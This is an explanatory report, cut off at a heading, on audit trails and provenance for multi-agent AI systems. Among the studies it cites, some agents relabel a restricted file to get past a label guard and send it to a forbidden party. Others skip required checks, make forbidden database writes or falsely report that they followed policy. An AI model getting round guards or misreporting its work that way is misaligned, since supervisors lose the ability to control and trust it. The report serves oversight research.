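# Evidence trails for the decisions of AI agents: provenance, attribution and use by human supervisors

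## What an evidence trail is and who uses it

An evidence trail, or audit trail, is a record of what AI agents did during a task, complete and well protected enough for someone who was not there to work out what happened. The idea is older than AI agents. The *audit trail* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a chronological record from which someone can reconstruct and examine the events around a security-relevant operation, from start to result. With one program and one user, that record can be a short list. Record-keeping is harder with agents, because several may share a task and their combined result can break a rule even though each agent passes its own check. Someone investigating such a breach needs more than the last agent's output.

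### Agents that hand work to other agents

A language model by itself produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it, called the harness, gives it tools. The model writes a request to run code or send a message, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes its next request based on that result. There is no agreed definition of an agent, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a workable one: an AI system with tools that let it take actions, including sending messages to other agents. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts.

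AI agents now routinely send messages to other agents, and coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all support this. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a main agent splits the job into sub-tasks and gives each to a sub-agent. The sub-agent works in its own context window (the text a model can see at one time), with its own instructions and a restricted list of tools, and returns a concise summary when it finishes. Sub-agents can run in parallel, up to 128 at once in the open-source harness that Ding and colleagues used. Nearly half of their 166 test tasks need no sub-agents, but the ideal plan for one of the others, a presentation surveying research papers, uses nine in three waves.

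Sub-agents return summaries so that the main agent's context doesn't fill up with search results. This also makes the system awkward to investigate, because the main agent never receives most of what its sub-agents read. If the harness deletes a sub-agent's context at the end, the only record of its work is a paragraph of summary.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish delegating from merely dividing up work, because delegating a task also transfers authority and responsibility. If a manager asks agent A for something, A asks B, B asks C, and C changes a customer's record, that sequence of hand-offs is the delegation chain. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management research for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without examining them. They argue that in current models this zone covers nearly anything that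 does not trip a safety filter, so a small misunderstanding by A can reach C without any agent questioning it. They give no experimental evidence for this, though it is plausible.

### Why the supervisor was probably not watching

The supervisor is the human who oversees agents, investigates breaches and decides what to do about them. In principle, this person could watch everything as it happens. This would be manageable for most runs, since Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code put the median stretch of unbroken work at about 45 seconds. Long runs are harder to watch, and at the 99.9th percentile, stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Musselwhite (2026), in *AI advancing faster than expected as AIG builds multi-agentic solution*, quotes the chief executive of the insurer AIG as saying that agents which once ran for less than an hour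 can now run for up to 30 hours.

Being present while an agent works also helps less than one might hope. Claude Code used to ask its users, by default, to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a research firm replaced one ordinary request with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check, which stopped 89% of the same commands, and the testers were working on code that was not theirs. Even with those limitations, the figures suggest that a person who clicks "approve" is an unreliable source on what the agent did. Since August 2026 the automatic check has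 been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans, so many actions now go ahead without a person looking at them.

The company that supplies the model usually cannot keep a full record of what an agent did, so whoever runs the agent has to. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in its own product, but it has no reliable way to group separate requests into sessions when customers build their own agents on its models. In its study, it had to analyse each of those customers' tool calls in isolation.

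Many organisations apparently cannot trace an agent's actions to the human who authorised them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a request that passes from a human to a coordinating agent, then to a sub-agent, a retrieval agent and finally a piece of software that writes to a database. Each can present a valid identity while nothing connects the final write to the human who authorised the task. According to the paper, this is worse than a call with no credentials, because everything about it looks legitimate. The paper cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. It qualifies the figure with "if representative", which seems right for a single survey.

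### Logs, traces, provenance and evidence trails

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have. The supervisor then has to work out what happened from whatever records exist.

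The record of an agent's actions is probably a log. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, an introduction from an open project for monitoring software, defines a log as a timestamped message from a component, which need not be tied to any particular request. For example, a log line might read "10:42:07, email tool, message sent". This line is accurate but nearly useless, because it doesn't show who wanted the email sent or what the agent had read before writing it.

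In ordinary software, a trace follows one request through all the services that handle it. For agents, it is the ordered record of one run, including its instructions, messages, tool calls, results, approvals and hand-offs. In an example from Nian and colleagues, the agent read the customer record, queried the service, drafted the email, hit a policy check that blocked the draft, wrote a second draft, got the employee's approval and sent it. They include the blocked draft because a supervisor who can see only the database query and the sent email cannot tell whether the email passed the policy check the first time or the agent got round the check by retrying.

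Even a full trace gives only the order of events, which is weak evidence of what depended on what. It shows that the agent opened the customer record before it wrote the email, but not whether anything from the record ended up in the text. That link is part of the email's provenance. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing, which others can use to judge how far to trust it. For example, provenance information could show that the account balance in the email's second paragraph came from the customer record, which the agent opened to carry out the employee's request. Permissions and actions also have provenance, and the source of a permission may matter more to a supervisor than the source of a number.

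An evidence trail is a trace with provenance, kept and protected so that an outsider can check it. For example, the whole email run with its sources is an evidence trail if it is kept in a store where nobody can change an entry without the change showing. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) gives a good test: a party that was absent should be able to reconstruct events from evidence it can check for itself. Independent checking is the harder requirement, and even an honest vendor's assurance that its agent behaved does not meet it.

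### Accountability, auditability and auditing

People use the words accountability, auditability and auditing loosely, but Nian and colleagues distinguish them. Accountability is the goal, which is met when someone can determine whether the system complied with policy (the rules that agents' actions must satisfy) and assign responsibility for violations. Auditability is a property of a system that produces, keeps and makes available enough trustworthy evidence to reach that goal. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility. In the email case, the supervisor does the auditing on the morning after the complaint, and auditability depends on what the harness stored the day before.

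They write the result of a sound audit as a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action in question, c the context in which it occurred, ν the finding on compliance, r the component or chain of components responsible, and σ the guarantee that nobody has tampered with the record. A gap in any of the five leaves the verdict incomplete or untrustworthy. It can also be impossible to reach a finding on compliance. Suppose the policy requires prior approval for any email containing customer data, but the record has no field for approvals. Then no one can establish from the record whether the rule was followed. Nian and colleagues call this outcome undecidable, and adding more log entries of the same kind would not change it.

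Their central claim, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, is nearly true by definition. Their claim that most deployed systems fall short is empirical, but the evidence for it is indirect. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, using a tool built by the authors' own group, produced 617 security findings. A security flaw does not necessarily mean that a record is missing, and the authors offer the count only as a lower bound. They did not examine commercial systems and have not yet fully audited any deployed system.

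Blocking bad actions before they happen is a reasonable priority, but it does not remove the need for an evidence trail. Nian and colleagues favour blocking, and point out that an action the software allowed still needs a trace, as does a human's decision to override a block. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) gives a stronger reason to keep a trail: harm in these systems comes from combinations and long causal chains, so inspecting any one component will not reveal it. If that is right, some breaches will get past every block that checks one step at a time, and will first become visible in the trail.

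Such records are useful to accident investigators as well as company supervisors. After an accident with a drone or a robot, investigators want one unbroken record of what the machine sensed, decided and then did. Operators of power grids and communication networks have similar needs. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) notes that rules for vehicle software already require this kind of traceability, while agents for drones and robots, power grids and communication networks face no equivalent requirement. It predicts that the first such requirement will probably come only after an incident forces it.

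### An insurance application with four exceptions

The email example involves only one agent. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives a better example of a joint breach, a case from commercial insurance invented to illustrate a type of failure. The setting is realistic. Musselwhite reports that AIG is testing a system in which one agent extracts data from applications, another evaluates the risk against the company's guidelines, and a third compares prices. The agents pass work to one another under human oversight.

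In the invented case, the insurer requires any application with three or more material exceptions to go to a senior person. A material exception is a departure from the insurer's guidelines serious enough to matter. A fixed piece of software, the escalation router, applies this rule, and no agent controls it. One application goes through as follows.

| Component | What it does | Exceptions left |
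|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Flags an expired certificate, a mismatch over two locations and one address, an unclassified past loss, and a discrepancy in floor area | 4 |
| Normalization | Merges the two locations into one property under a corrected address | 3 |
| Loss reconciliation | Matches the past loss to a claim already on file and removes it as a duplicate | 2 |
| Materiality classification | Finds the floor-area discrepancy within a five-percent tolerance and marks it immaterial | 1 |
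| Escalation router | Reads a count of one, compares it with the threshold of three, and does not escalate | 1 |

No senior person sees the application. Some weeks later, say, a supervisor comes across it and wonders why.

The router's log would show a count of one and a threshold of three, but not the original count of four. To recover that count, the supervisor needs the original list from extraction and a record of what each later component did to it, including the exceptions that were dropped, which routine database cleanup is likely to have deleted.

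Whether the rule was broken depends partly on whether it refers to the count that extraction produced or the count that reached the router. It also depends on whether the removals fixed errors or were judgement calls, a distinction that Kurady and colleagues draw. If a retry has stored the same record twice, deleting the copy is a fix, because there is one right answer. Accepting a discrepancy in floor area is a judgement call, because a reasonable person could have decided otherwise. Kurady and colleagues treat all three removals as judgement calls, but on the facts they give, that is obvious only for the floor area. The merged locations could be a correction, and a supervisor would want to see the addresses to check.

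Three components each removed one exception, within the scope the insurer had approved for it, and the router calculated correctly from the number it received. The sequence of steps alone does not show how much each contributed to the outcome.

The supervisor also needs to know whether to trust the record. If the component that removed an exception also wrote the only note explaining why, or if someone could have edited the file in the weeks since, the answers to the other questions are only as reliable as that note.

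## What a final pass or fail result leaves out

A dashboard would probably count the insurance application with four exceptions as a success, because every component finished its work. A pass or fail result like this shows how a run ended but not how it got there. It is of little use to a supervisor investigating a breach, and even a perfect score can hide differences that should change what the supervisor does next.

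### Two ways to reach zero violations

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), the first study from the POLIS research programme, compares ways of stopping agents from sending a restricted file to the wrong organisation. In each run, an organisation, Alpha, owns a file that needs specialist work, and a planning agent, Agent A, decides who will do it. Agent B is a specialist inside Alpha, and Agent C is a specialist at another organisation, Beta. Sending the file to Beta breaks Alpha's rule unless someone approves the transfer or the file first goes through a clean-up that Alpha has explicitly authorised. Agent A can do the task, hand it over, transform the file, ask for approval or refuse, and it has at most six actions. If a guard (software outside the model that allows or blocks actions) denies one of them, Agent A can try something else.

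X also gave Agent A a reason to break the rule. Using Beta's specialist always earns 10 points, while the score for keeping the work inside Alpha starts at 10 and falls to 8, 5 and 2 as the pressure rises. Getting approval first earns 9, so Agent A always has a permitted option that is nearly as good. Six business settings, four levels of pressure and four kinds of scenario make 96 cases. Four models played each case under each of six treatments, for 384 runs per treatment.

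| Treatment | What the agent knows | What can block an action | Runs that broke the rule | Runs completed within the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nothing about the restriction | Nothing | 46 | 332 |
| Short rule | A brief rule about the boundary between organisations | Nothing | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed rule | A full rule, which adds that summarising or relabelling a file does not lift its restriction | Nothing | 0 | 365 |
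| Detailed rule with permission | The full rule and the file's original permission | Nothing | 7 | 359 |
| Label guard | That a guard checks the file's current label | A guard that reads the current label | 22 | 358 |
| Origin guard | That a guard checks where the file came from, and that ordinary changes keep the restriction | A guard that reads the original permission and any later approval | 0 | 367 |

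The detailed rule and the origin guard had practically the same final results, but agents behaved quite differently under them. No agent attempted a forbidden action in the 384 runs with the detailed rule, while agents did so in 51 runs with the origin guard, which stopped every attempt. In 44 of those runs the agent then finished the task in a permitted way, and in the other seven it never finished. Agents with no rule broke the restriction in 46 runs, so the origin guard seems to have changed what happened without much changing what agents tried to do.

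All 22 violations under the label guard came from one kind of scenario, in which an ordinary change to the file also changes its label to "transfer allowed" although Alpha's restriction still applies. There were 96 such runs, and the origin guard let nothing through in the matching 96. The label guard worked as designed, but it relied on a label that the agent could edit. In one run, the model DeepSeek V3.2 recognised that the current label ruled out the better-paid route, relabelled the file, and sent it to Beta. No instruction had suggested looking for a loophole. X declines to call this deception, which seems right because the weakness was a deliberate part of the game.

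The experiment was small and artificial. Only Agent A made decisions. When it handed the file to a specialist, the test software marked the task as complete, so Agents B and C never ran. The results therefore concern one agent's choice of route rather than interaction between agents. The agents under the detailed rule and those under the origin guard also had different information. Those under the guard were told in their instructions that they would keep control after a denial, which may have made an attempt seem low-risk.

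The number of violations also varied widely by model. DeepSeek V3.2 caused 18 of the 22 violations under the label guard and Mistral Small 4 caused the other four, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini caused none. In a follow-up on harder cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also got past the label guard in 25% of runs, and Qwen3 235B did so in 16.7%. All of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

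Finally, the true violation rate may be above zero even though 384 runs produced no violations. X puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval at about 0.99%. If the true rate were 1%, 384 independent runs would still produce no violations about one time in fifty.

### What a supervisor can do with attempts and blocks

The record of attempts gives a supervisor some reason to treat the detailed rule and the origin guard differently, which the two zeros alone do not.

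Under the detailed rule, compliance depended entirely on the model following the text, because nothing else would have blocked a violation. It therefore makes sense to retest whenever the model, the rule or the wording of the task changes. X's follow-up supports this. When the tasks were reworded without changing their meaning, agents under the detailed rule broke it in 1.7% of runs, while the origin guard still let no violations through.

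The 51 attempts under the origin guard mean that the guard was what stopped the agents. A supervisor would want to make sure that agents can't bypass it and that nobody can alter the permissions it reads. The supervisor should also find out why the agents keep choosing Beta. In the experiment they chose it for the payoff, but in a real company the internal specialists might be slow, which someone could fix. The supervisor might also combine the guard with the detailed rule, which X did not test. Someone also has to deal with the seven unfinished tasks.

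The label guard's alerts would have pointed mostly to the wrong runs. It blocked at least one action in 32 runs, and eight of those went on to break the rule. A supervisor who investigated only the alerts would have missed the other 14 violations, which happened in runs without a block. Finding them would take a search for files whose label changed shortly before a transfer, which requires a record of label changes.

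Blocks are also common in ordinary work, so a block is a reason to look at a run rather than proof of bad intent. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents under company-style security restrictions that the agents did not know about in advance. Under the strictest settings, 675 of 2,051 runs hit at least one block. Denied network connections made up 90.5% of all blocks, mostly because agents kept retrying. On tasks where the restrictions ruled out the standard solution, failing runs had 2.7 times as many blocks as passing runs. Many blocks in one run may therefore mean only that the agent is stuck.

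A supervisor also should not assume that blocked agents usually find a legitimate way to finish, as they did in 44 of X's 51 runs. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports tests in which agents recovered from only 5.5% of denied actions when the guard refused without explanation, and from 9.1% when it explained what was missing. The gap is smaller than it looks, because these figures count actions while X's count runs, and X's game always left a permitted route open. The recovery rate probably depends heavily on whether a permitted route exists and whether the agent can identify it.

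### Passing runs that skipped a step

In X's experiment, a pass at least meant that nobody had broken the rule. Many tests of agents do not check whether rules were broken. Much of the evidence comes from tau-bench and its successors, tau2-bench and tau3-bench. In these tests, an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers and must follow a written policy, but the score depends mainly on whether the final database matches the correct one.

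In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 that tau-bench had passed, and found that between 27% and 78% of them contained a violation. They defined violations broadly, including misstating the policy to a customer or ignoring a customer's stated preference. They also relied on GPT-5 to find most of the violations, including its own, so the range is best read as rough. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) similarly found procedural violations in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring tau2-bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

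*PolicyGuide* (2026) uses a narrower, less subjective test, which checks whether the agent looked up the required information before it changed a record. In passing runs by a standard agent, 25.4% of the changes to airline records and 47.6% of the changes to retail records lacked a required lookup. For example, an agent might cancel a booking without checking that the fare allows it, and turn out to be right. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) calls such cases near misses and reports them in 8 to 17% of record changes on the airline tasks. The rates vary with the agent and with which lookups count as required, but none is small. A supervisor would want to know about near misses because an agent that skips the fare check will wrongly cancel a booking when the fare doesn't allow it.

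The agent's own closing message is a worse guide than the benchmark's score. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test in which agents must follow a long company handbook, nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. The rest of the transcript can also hide a failure. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that 78% of the failures it observed on tau2-bench's airline tasks were silent, meaning that the database was wrong but the conversation looked clean to the person watching.

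A fail result also doesn't show what went wrong. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested agents on customer-management tasks, some of which forbid certain actions. Agents failed 876 of the 2,640 runs on the tasks with forbidden actions, but in 644 of those failures they did nothing forbidden and only left the work incomplete or got it wrong. A supervisor looking for breaches would need to pick out the other 232. An agent can also fail without making a mistake. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a tau2-bench run in which the agent made all the right changes and correctly told the customer that two remaining flights cost $708 in total. The official check failed the run because the reply did not contain the number 1628.

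### Rules that the record cannot settle

Nian and colleagues want an audit to produce a five-part verdict, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), which makes it easy to see how much a pass or fail result omits. For the insurance application, a supervisor would have to fill in the parts roughly as follows.

| Part of the verdict | What the supervisor needs |
|---|---|
| s, the action | The router's decision not to escalate |
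| c, the context | The four original exceptions, and the three removals that came before the decision |
| ν, the finding on compliance | "Comply" or "violate", under a stated reading of the escalation rule |
| r, the responsible chain | The components that removed exceptions, and the router that acted on the reduced count |
| σ, the integrity guarantee | Whatever protects the record against later changes, from nothing at all to a digital signature |

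A result such as "completed, not escalated" records the action but none of the other four parts. A separate check on the router might add "comply", but only for the router's own step. The breach, if it was one, came from a combination of several steps that were each permitted.

The finding on compliance can also be "undecidable", as in the earlier email case, where the record had no field for approvals. Nian and colleagues prove that one missing field is enough to cause this. Their proof takes a rule that a machine could check, the fields needed to check it, and all the steps in the run whose records could supply those fields. If any required field is missing from all of these records, a checker can't reach a finding and the rule is undecidable. The same omission can also make every other rule that needs the field undecidable.

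In the insurance case, if the insurer stores only the count of exceptions that reaches the router, two different applications can leave the same record. One starts with four exceptions and loses three on the way, while the other has one from the start. Both records show a count of one and no escalation. If the rule refers to the original count, only the first application broke it. Any method that reads only the record must give the same answer for both, so it will either be wrong about one of them or give no answer. Without the original count, the insurer also couldn't check compliance with a rule that limits how many exceptions one component may remove, or a rule that requires a second opinion when removals bring an application below the threshold.

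The proof is a little too strict, because some cases can be decided without every field. If the router escalated an application, the insurer met the rule whatever the original count was. But this does not help much, because the applications that remain undecidable are the ones a supervisor would worry about, those that no senior person saw.

An empty field can also be ambiguous. If a trace contains no approval, perhaps nobody approved the action, or perhaps the software never recorded approvals. Nian and colleagues suggest that telling these apart may require explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, and they treat the problem as open.

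*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) checks whether agents complied with policy on tau3-bench and on ClawsBench, a set of simulated office tasks. The existing labels covered task outcomes and some safety requirements but not policy compliance, so the researchers had to relabel the runs. They also changed the harness so that agents made more structured tool calls, which are easier to check. With the new labels, they found at least one policy violation in 123 of 164 tau3-bench runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and in 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both are small models, and stronger ones would presumably do better.

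Even a complete record will not settle whether an agent followed every rule. The proof covers only rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". A rule like "do not disclose information that could identify the customer" calls for judgement however good the trace is. Even a rule that looks mechanical can be unclear. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from the airline tasks, where agents disagreed about whether upgrading a passenger's cabin first allows changes to a flight that otherwise could not be changed. Each answer was defensible under the written policy, but the benchmark accepted only one. The insurer's rule is also unclear until someone decides which count it refers to.

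### Asking another model to judge compliance

When a rule needs judgement and there are too many runs for people to read, companies often give the transcript to another language model and ask for a verdict. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested how well this works on 2,160 runs of tau2-bench's airline and retail tasks. Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any automatic verdict, and Im compared four automatic evaluators with these human labels. The language model used as the judge in the main comparison was GPT-4.1 mini.

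| Evaluator | What it uses | Agreement with the human labels on policy compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own score | The correct final database and a list of required actions | 65.3% |
| Model as judge | The transcript | 67.2% |
| Model as judge, with the policy | The transcript and the full policy | 67.1% |
| Write check | Whether the task called for a database change, and whether one happened | 59.5% |
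| Answering "compliant" every time | Nothing | 68.8% |

No evaluator beat the rule of always answering "compliant". A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better on the labelled runs, with 59.9% agreement from the transcript alone and 46.0% when it also had the policy. With the policy it became very strict, failing 40 of the 55 runs that had no fault of any kind in the human labels.

The confidence interval for the constant answer runs from 59.1% to 77.6%, so most of these differences could be chance. An evaluator that always answers "compliant" will also never find a violation, so the results do not show that a constant answer is as good as a judge. The human labels are not very reliable either. The two people agreed on policy compliance in 65% of the runs at first, and in 74% after they had met and settled on a narrower criterion. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance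 and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was still only 0.306. The study does show that nobody should treat a judge's "compliant" as a finding on compliance without first testing that judge on labelled cases.

The evidence is clearer for one serious type of error, in which an agent changes the database when the policy required it to refuse. The human labels confirmed 11 of these forbidden writes. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel. The GPT-4.1 mini judge passed all 11, with or without the policy, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed six when it had only the transcript. These mistakes were hardly random, because GPT-4.1 mini gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when Im asked it twice.

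The write check, which uses no model, caught all 11 runs with forbidden writes. That perfect score is partly built in, because a run counted as a forbidden write only if an unexpected change had occurred, and the check looks for unexpected changes. Someone must also specify beforehand which requests should lead to a change. The check cannot tell whether an expected change was the right one, and it missed 25 runs where the change was wrong. But it is nearly free to run, and it finds a type of error that the judges mostly overlooked.

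Better judges may be possible. *CompliBench* (2026), which tests models on artificial conversations with planted violations, also found that leading models were only modestly accurate. However, a small 8-billion-parameter model matched or beat them after training on the benchmark's data, and the improvement carried over to unfamiliar domains. It is uncertain whether the model would do as well on real transcripts, where violations are not planted.

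Im's study also describes a fault that pass rates alone could not have explained. Im added safeguards that checked each database change before it happened, but they did not significantly reduce forbidden writes. For GPT-4.1 on the retail tasks, they appeared, if anything, to do harm. With safeguards, 17 runs that had previously succeeded failed, while four that had failed succeeded. The traces suggested a reason. In one run, the checker repeatedly rejected a legitimate change to an order because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. It read only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status began at character 950. Someone who saw only the pass rates might have blamed the agent or given up on safeguards instead of first fixing the length limit.

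### When a pass or fail result is enough

Pass or fail results make large comparisons possible, and software can compute them in moments where someone has specified the right answer. Davidovich and colleagues scored more than 9,600 runs this way, covering 12 agents, 89 tasks and three levels of security restriction. They found that the strictest restrictions lowered every agent's success rate, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, which nobody could have worked out by reading the traces one at a time.

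The researchers had to read some of the failures because a few of the checks were wrong. On one task, every agent failed under the strictest restrictions because the check looked for a tool in only one location, which the restrictions had closed off. Correcting the check raised the success rate on that task from zero to 80.6%.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil-society groups, warns that close monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that badly tuned alerts can overwhelm the people who receive them. How much this monitoring finds depends on the work. Without safeguards, Im's agents made forbidden writes in 58 of 300 airline runs but in only 2 of 240 retail runs. A supervisor who read every retail trace would read about 120 for each one that contained a forbidden write.

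When serious errors are rare and easy to undo, supervisors can reasonably rely on a pass or fail result and check an occasional sample of full traces. An insurer could treat an agent's internal summary of an application this way, but probably not the decision to skip senior review.

An organisation has to record a trace while the agent is running, though it can read it later. Nian and colleagues point out that no later analysis can recover a field that left no mark in the surviving record. As a low-effort routine, Im suggests storing the traces, rerunning the write check on a fresh set of runs whenever the software changes, and sending a person only the runs whose label differs from before.

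## What gets recorded and how the records are linked

Before a run, an organisation has to decide what to record and where. It also has to decide how the records will refer to each other, because a supervisor can do little with accurate records that can't be connected.

### Where the recorder sits

A recorder can run at the model provider, in the harness, in a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in the service that receives the call. It captures different parts of the same action in each place. Suppose an agent marked the floor-area discrepancy in the insurance case as immaterial.

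The model provider receives text from the harness and returns the model's reply. Its logs could include both floor-area figures, the five-percent tolerance and the model's request to mark the discrepancy as immaterial, but they could not show whether the harness carried out that request. The provider may also be unable to tell which calls from the harness belong to the same run, as Anthropic found with customers who build their own agents.

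The harness is probably the best single place to record an agent's activity, because it assembles the model's input and carries out its tool calls. It can also record blocked attempts, approvals and hand-offs. However, it relies on tools to report their own results. If a tool returns "updated", the harness can record that reply but cannot confirm that the database changed.

A tool gateway checks calls and forwards them to the right tool. It can record calls from many agents in one format, even when their harnesses keep poor logs. But only the call passes through the gateway, so its records might show the request to mark the discrepancy as immaterial without the figures the model had read.

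The receiving service, here the insurer's database, can confirm that the change took effect, but it usually has little context beyond a valid credential, a time and the new value. The insurer would therefore want at least the harness's record and the database's record, linked by a shared identifier.

Some information can go unrecorded. Kurady and colleagues mention agent memory and reasoning that the software never emits as events, and outside tools that send no monitoring data. Clocks on different machines can also disagree, which makes the order of events uncertain.

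### What a useful record contains

The table shows what a record of the floor-area step might contain.

| Field | Example | What a supervisor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Acting agent | Materiality classification, with its model and version | Which component made the change |
| Principal | The underwriter who opened the review | On whose authority it acted |
| Task | Application number, and the instruction to assess each exception | Whether the action was part of the job |
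| Inputs | The current exceptions and both floor-area figures | What information was available |
| Arguments | "Mark floor-area discrepancy as immaterial" | What exactly the agent requested |
| Result | Confirmation from the database | Whether the change took effect |
| Policy version | The guidelines in force that day, with the five-percent tolerance | Which rule applied at the time |
| Decision | Allowed, as within the component's approved scope | Whether a guard examined the action, and what it concluded |
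| Approval | None required | Whether a human agreed to this action |
| Parent record | The hand-off from loss reconciliation | Where to look next |

Every record also needs a timestamp. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite work by Kekatos and colleagues on existing logs of agent runs, which rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Kekatos and colleagues' automatic monitor caught most attacks in those logs but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs, because it lacked this information. Shah and Kathrotia also propose counting how many times an agent has used each approval. Otherwise, an agent that retries a task or restarts after a crash can carry out an action several times when a human agreed to it once.

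Supervisors should not have to guess what an empty field means. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), which tests the security of software that runs agents' tools, requires the software to record explicitly that the caller's identity is unknown if a call fails before the software has established who is calling. A standard placeholder name does not count. The same approach would remove the ambiguity of an empty approval field.

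The task field can determine whether the other fields are usable. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an audit of a decision against an applicant in a regulated financial system. The system logged its agents' tool calls, but the auditors could not reliably work back from the case number to the document lookups and policy checks behind that decision. The developers then required every tool call to carry the case number, which let the internal auditors reconstruct the chain of tool calls for any case from its number alone. The fix required changes to every tool that had not been built to accept a case number, which is a good reason to include one from the start.

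### Spans and provenance graphs

OpenTelemetry, the open monitoring project, builds a trace out of spans. Each span records one operation's name, start and end times, and identifier, along with the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. These parent identifiers link the spans into a tree. In the insurance case, one span for the whole review could contain a span for each of the five components. The span for materiality classification could contain one span for its call to the model and another for its database update.

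A span tree shows what ran, how long it took and where an error occurred, but it is less helpful for explaining why the router received a count of one. The router and materiality classification would be separate branches under the same parent, and this nesting would not show that the router read a list that materiality classification had shortened.

W3C's PROV model was designed for this kind of dependency. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing such as a document or a list of exceptions. An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as a tool call. An agent, in PROV's broader sense, is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for an activity. Typed relations connect them:

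- *used* connects an activity to an entity that it read.
- *wasGeneratedBy* connects an entity to the activity that produced it.
- *wasDerivedFrom* connects an entity to an earlier entity that it came from.
- *wasAssociatedWith* connects an activity to the agent responsible for it.
- *actedOnBehalfOf* connects an agent to the agent or person who delegated the work.

These relations point from a result back to its origins, which helps someone trace the source of a bad outcome.

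PROV dates from 2013 and has no specific types for prompts or model responses. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It makes an AI agent a subtype of PROV's agent and treats each tool execution and model call as an activity. The model call uses a prompt, generates a response, and links to a description of the model with its name, provider and settings. If a tool relied on the model's response, a *wasInformedBy* link connects the tool execution to the model call. The software captures all this automatically once a developer adds one line above the tool's code and sends model calls through a wrapper.

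Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on a workflow that imitates a planned metal-printing process at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which an agent chooses the control settings for each layer. Each choice feeds into the next, so one error can spread through the print. A user who finds a strange decision can trace it back to the prompt and the sensor data, or forward to the later layers it affected. The demonstration shows that such queries are possible, but the paper does not measure how much of a real run the graph would capture.

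### The insurance application as a graph

In PROV's terms, the application with four exceptions needs only eleven records.

| Record | Type | Contents | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entity | The application as submitted | None |
| 2 | Activity | Extraction | Used 1 |
| 3 | Entity | List of four: certificate, locations, past loss, floor area | Generated by 2 |
| 4 | Activity | Normalization | Used 3 |
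| 5 | Entity | List of three: certificate, past loss, floor area | Generated by 4 |
| 6 | Activity | Loss reconciliation | Used 5 |
| 7 | Entity | List of two: certificate, floor area | Generated by 6 |
| 8 | Activity | Materiality classification | Used 7 |
| 9 | Entity | List of one: certificate | Generated by 8 |
| 10 | Activity | Escalation router | Used 9 |
| 11 | Entity | Decision not to escalate | Generated by 10 |

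The supervisor starts with record 11. A backward query follows "generated by" to the activity that produced the decision, then "used" to the list that this activity read, and repeats until it reaches the list that extraction produced:

11 → 10 → 9 → 8 → 7 → 6 → 5 → 4 → 3

Record 3 contains the four original exceptions. Comparing each list with the one before it shows which component removed each exception. For example, the past loss is in record 5 but not in record 7, so loss reconciliation removed it. Kurady and colleagues recommend that any check on the whole workflow recount the exceptions from the original records instead of relying on the number that reached the router.

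A real graph would have more branches, because loss reconciliation also read the insurer's claims file and normalization got a corrected address from somewhere. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a workflow with dozens of calls and thousands of retrieved documents produces a graph that is slow and costly to query. It mentions one solution, which is to record full provenance for high-risk actions and a summary for the rest. That would be risky here, because each removal looks like routine tidying. An insurer that kept full provenance only for the router's decision would lose the records that explain it.

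### If removed exceptions are deleted

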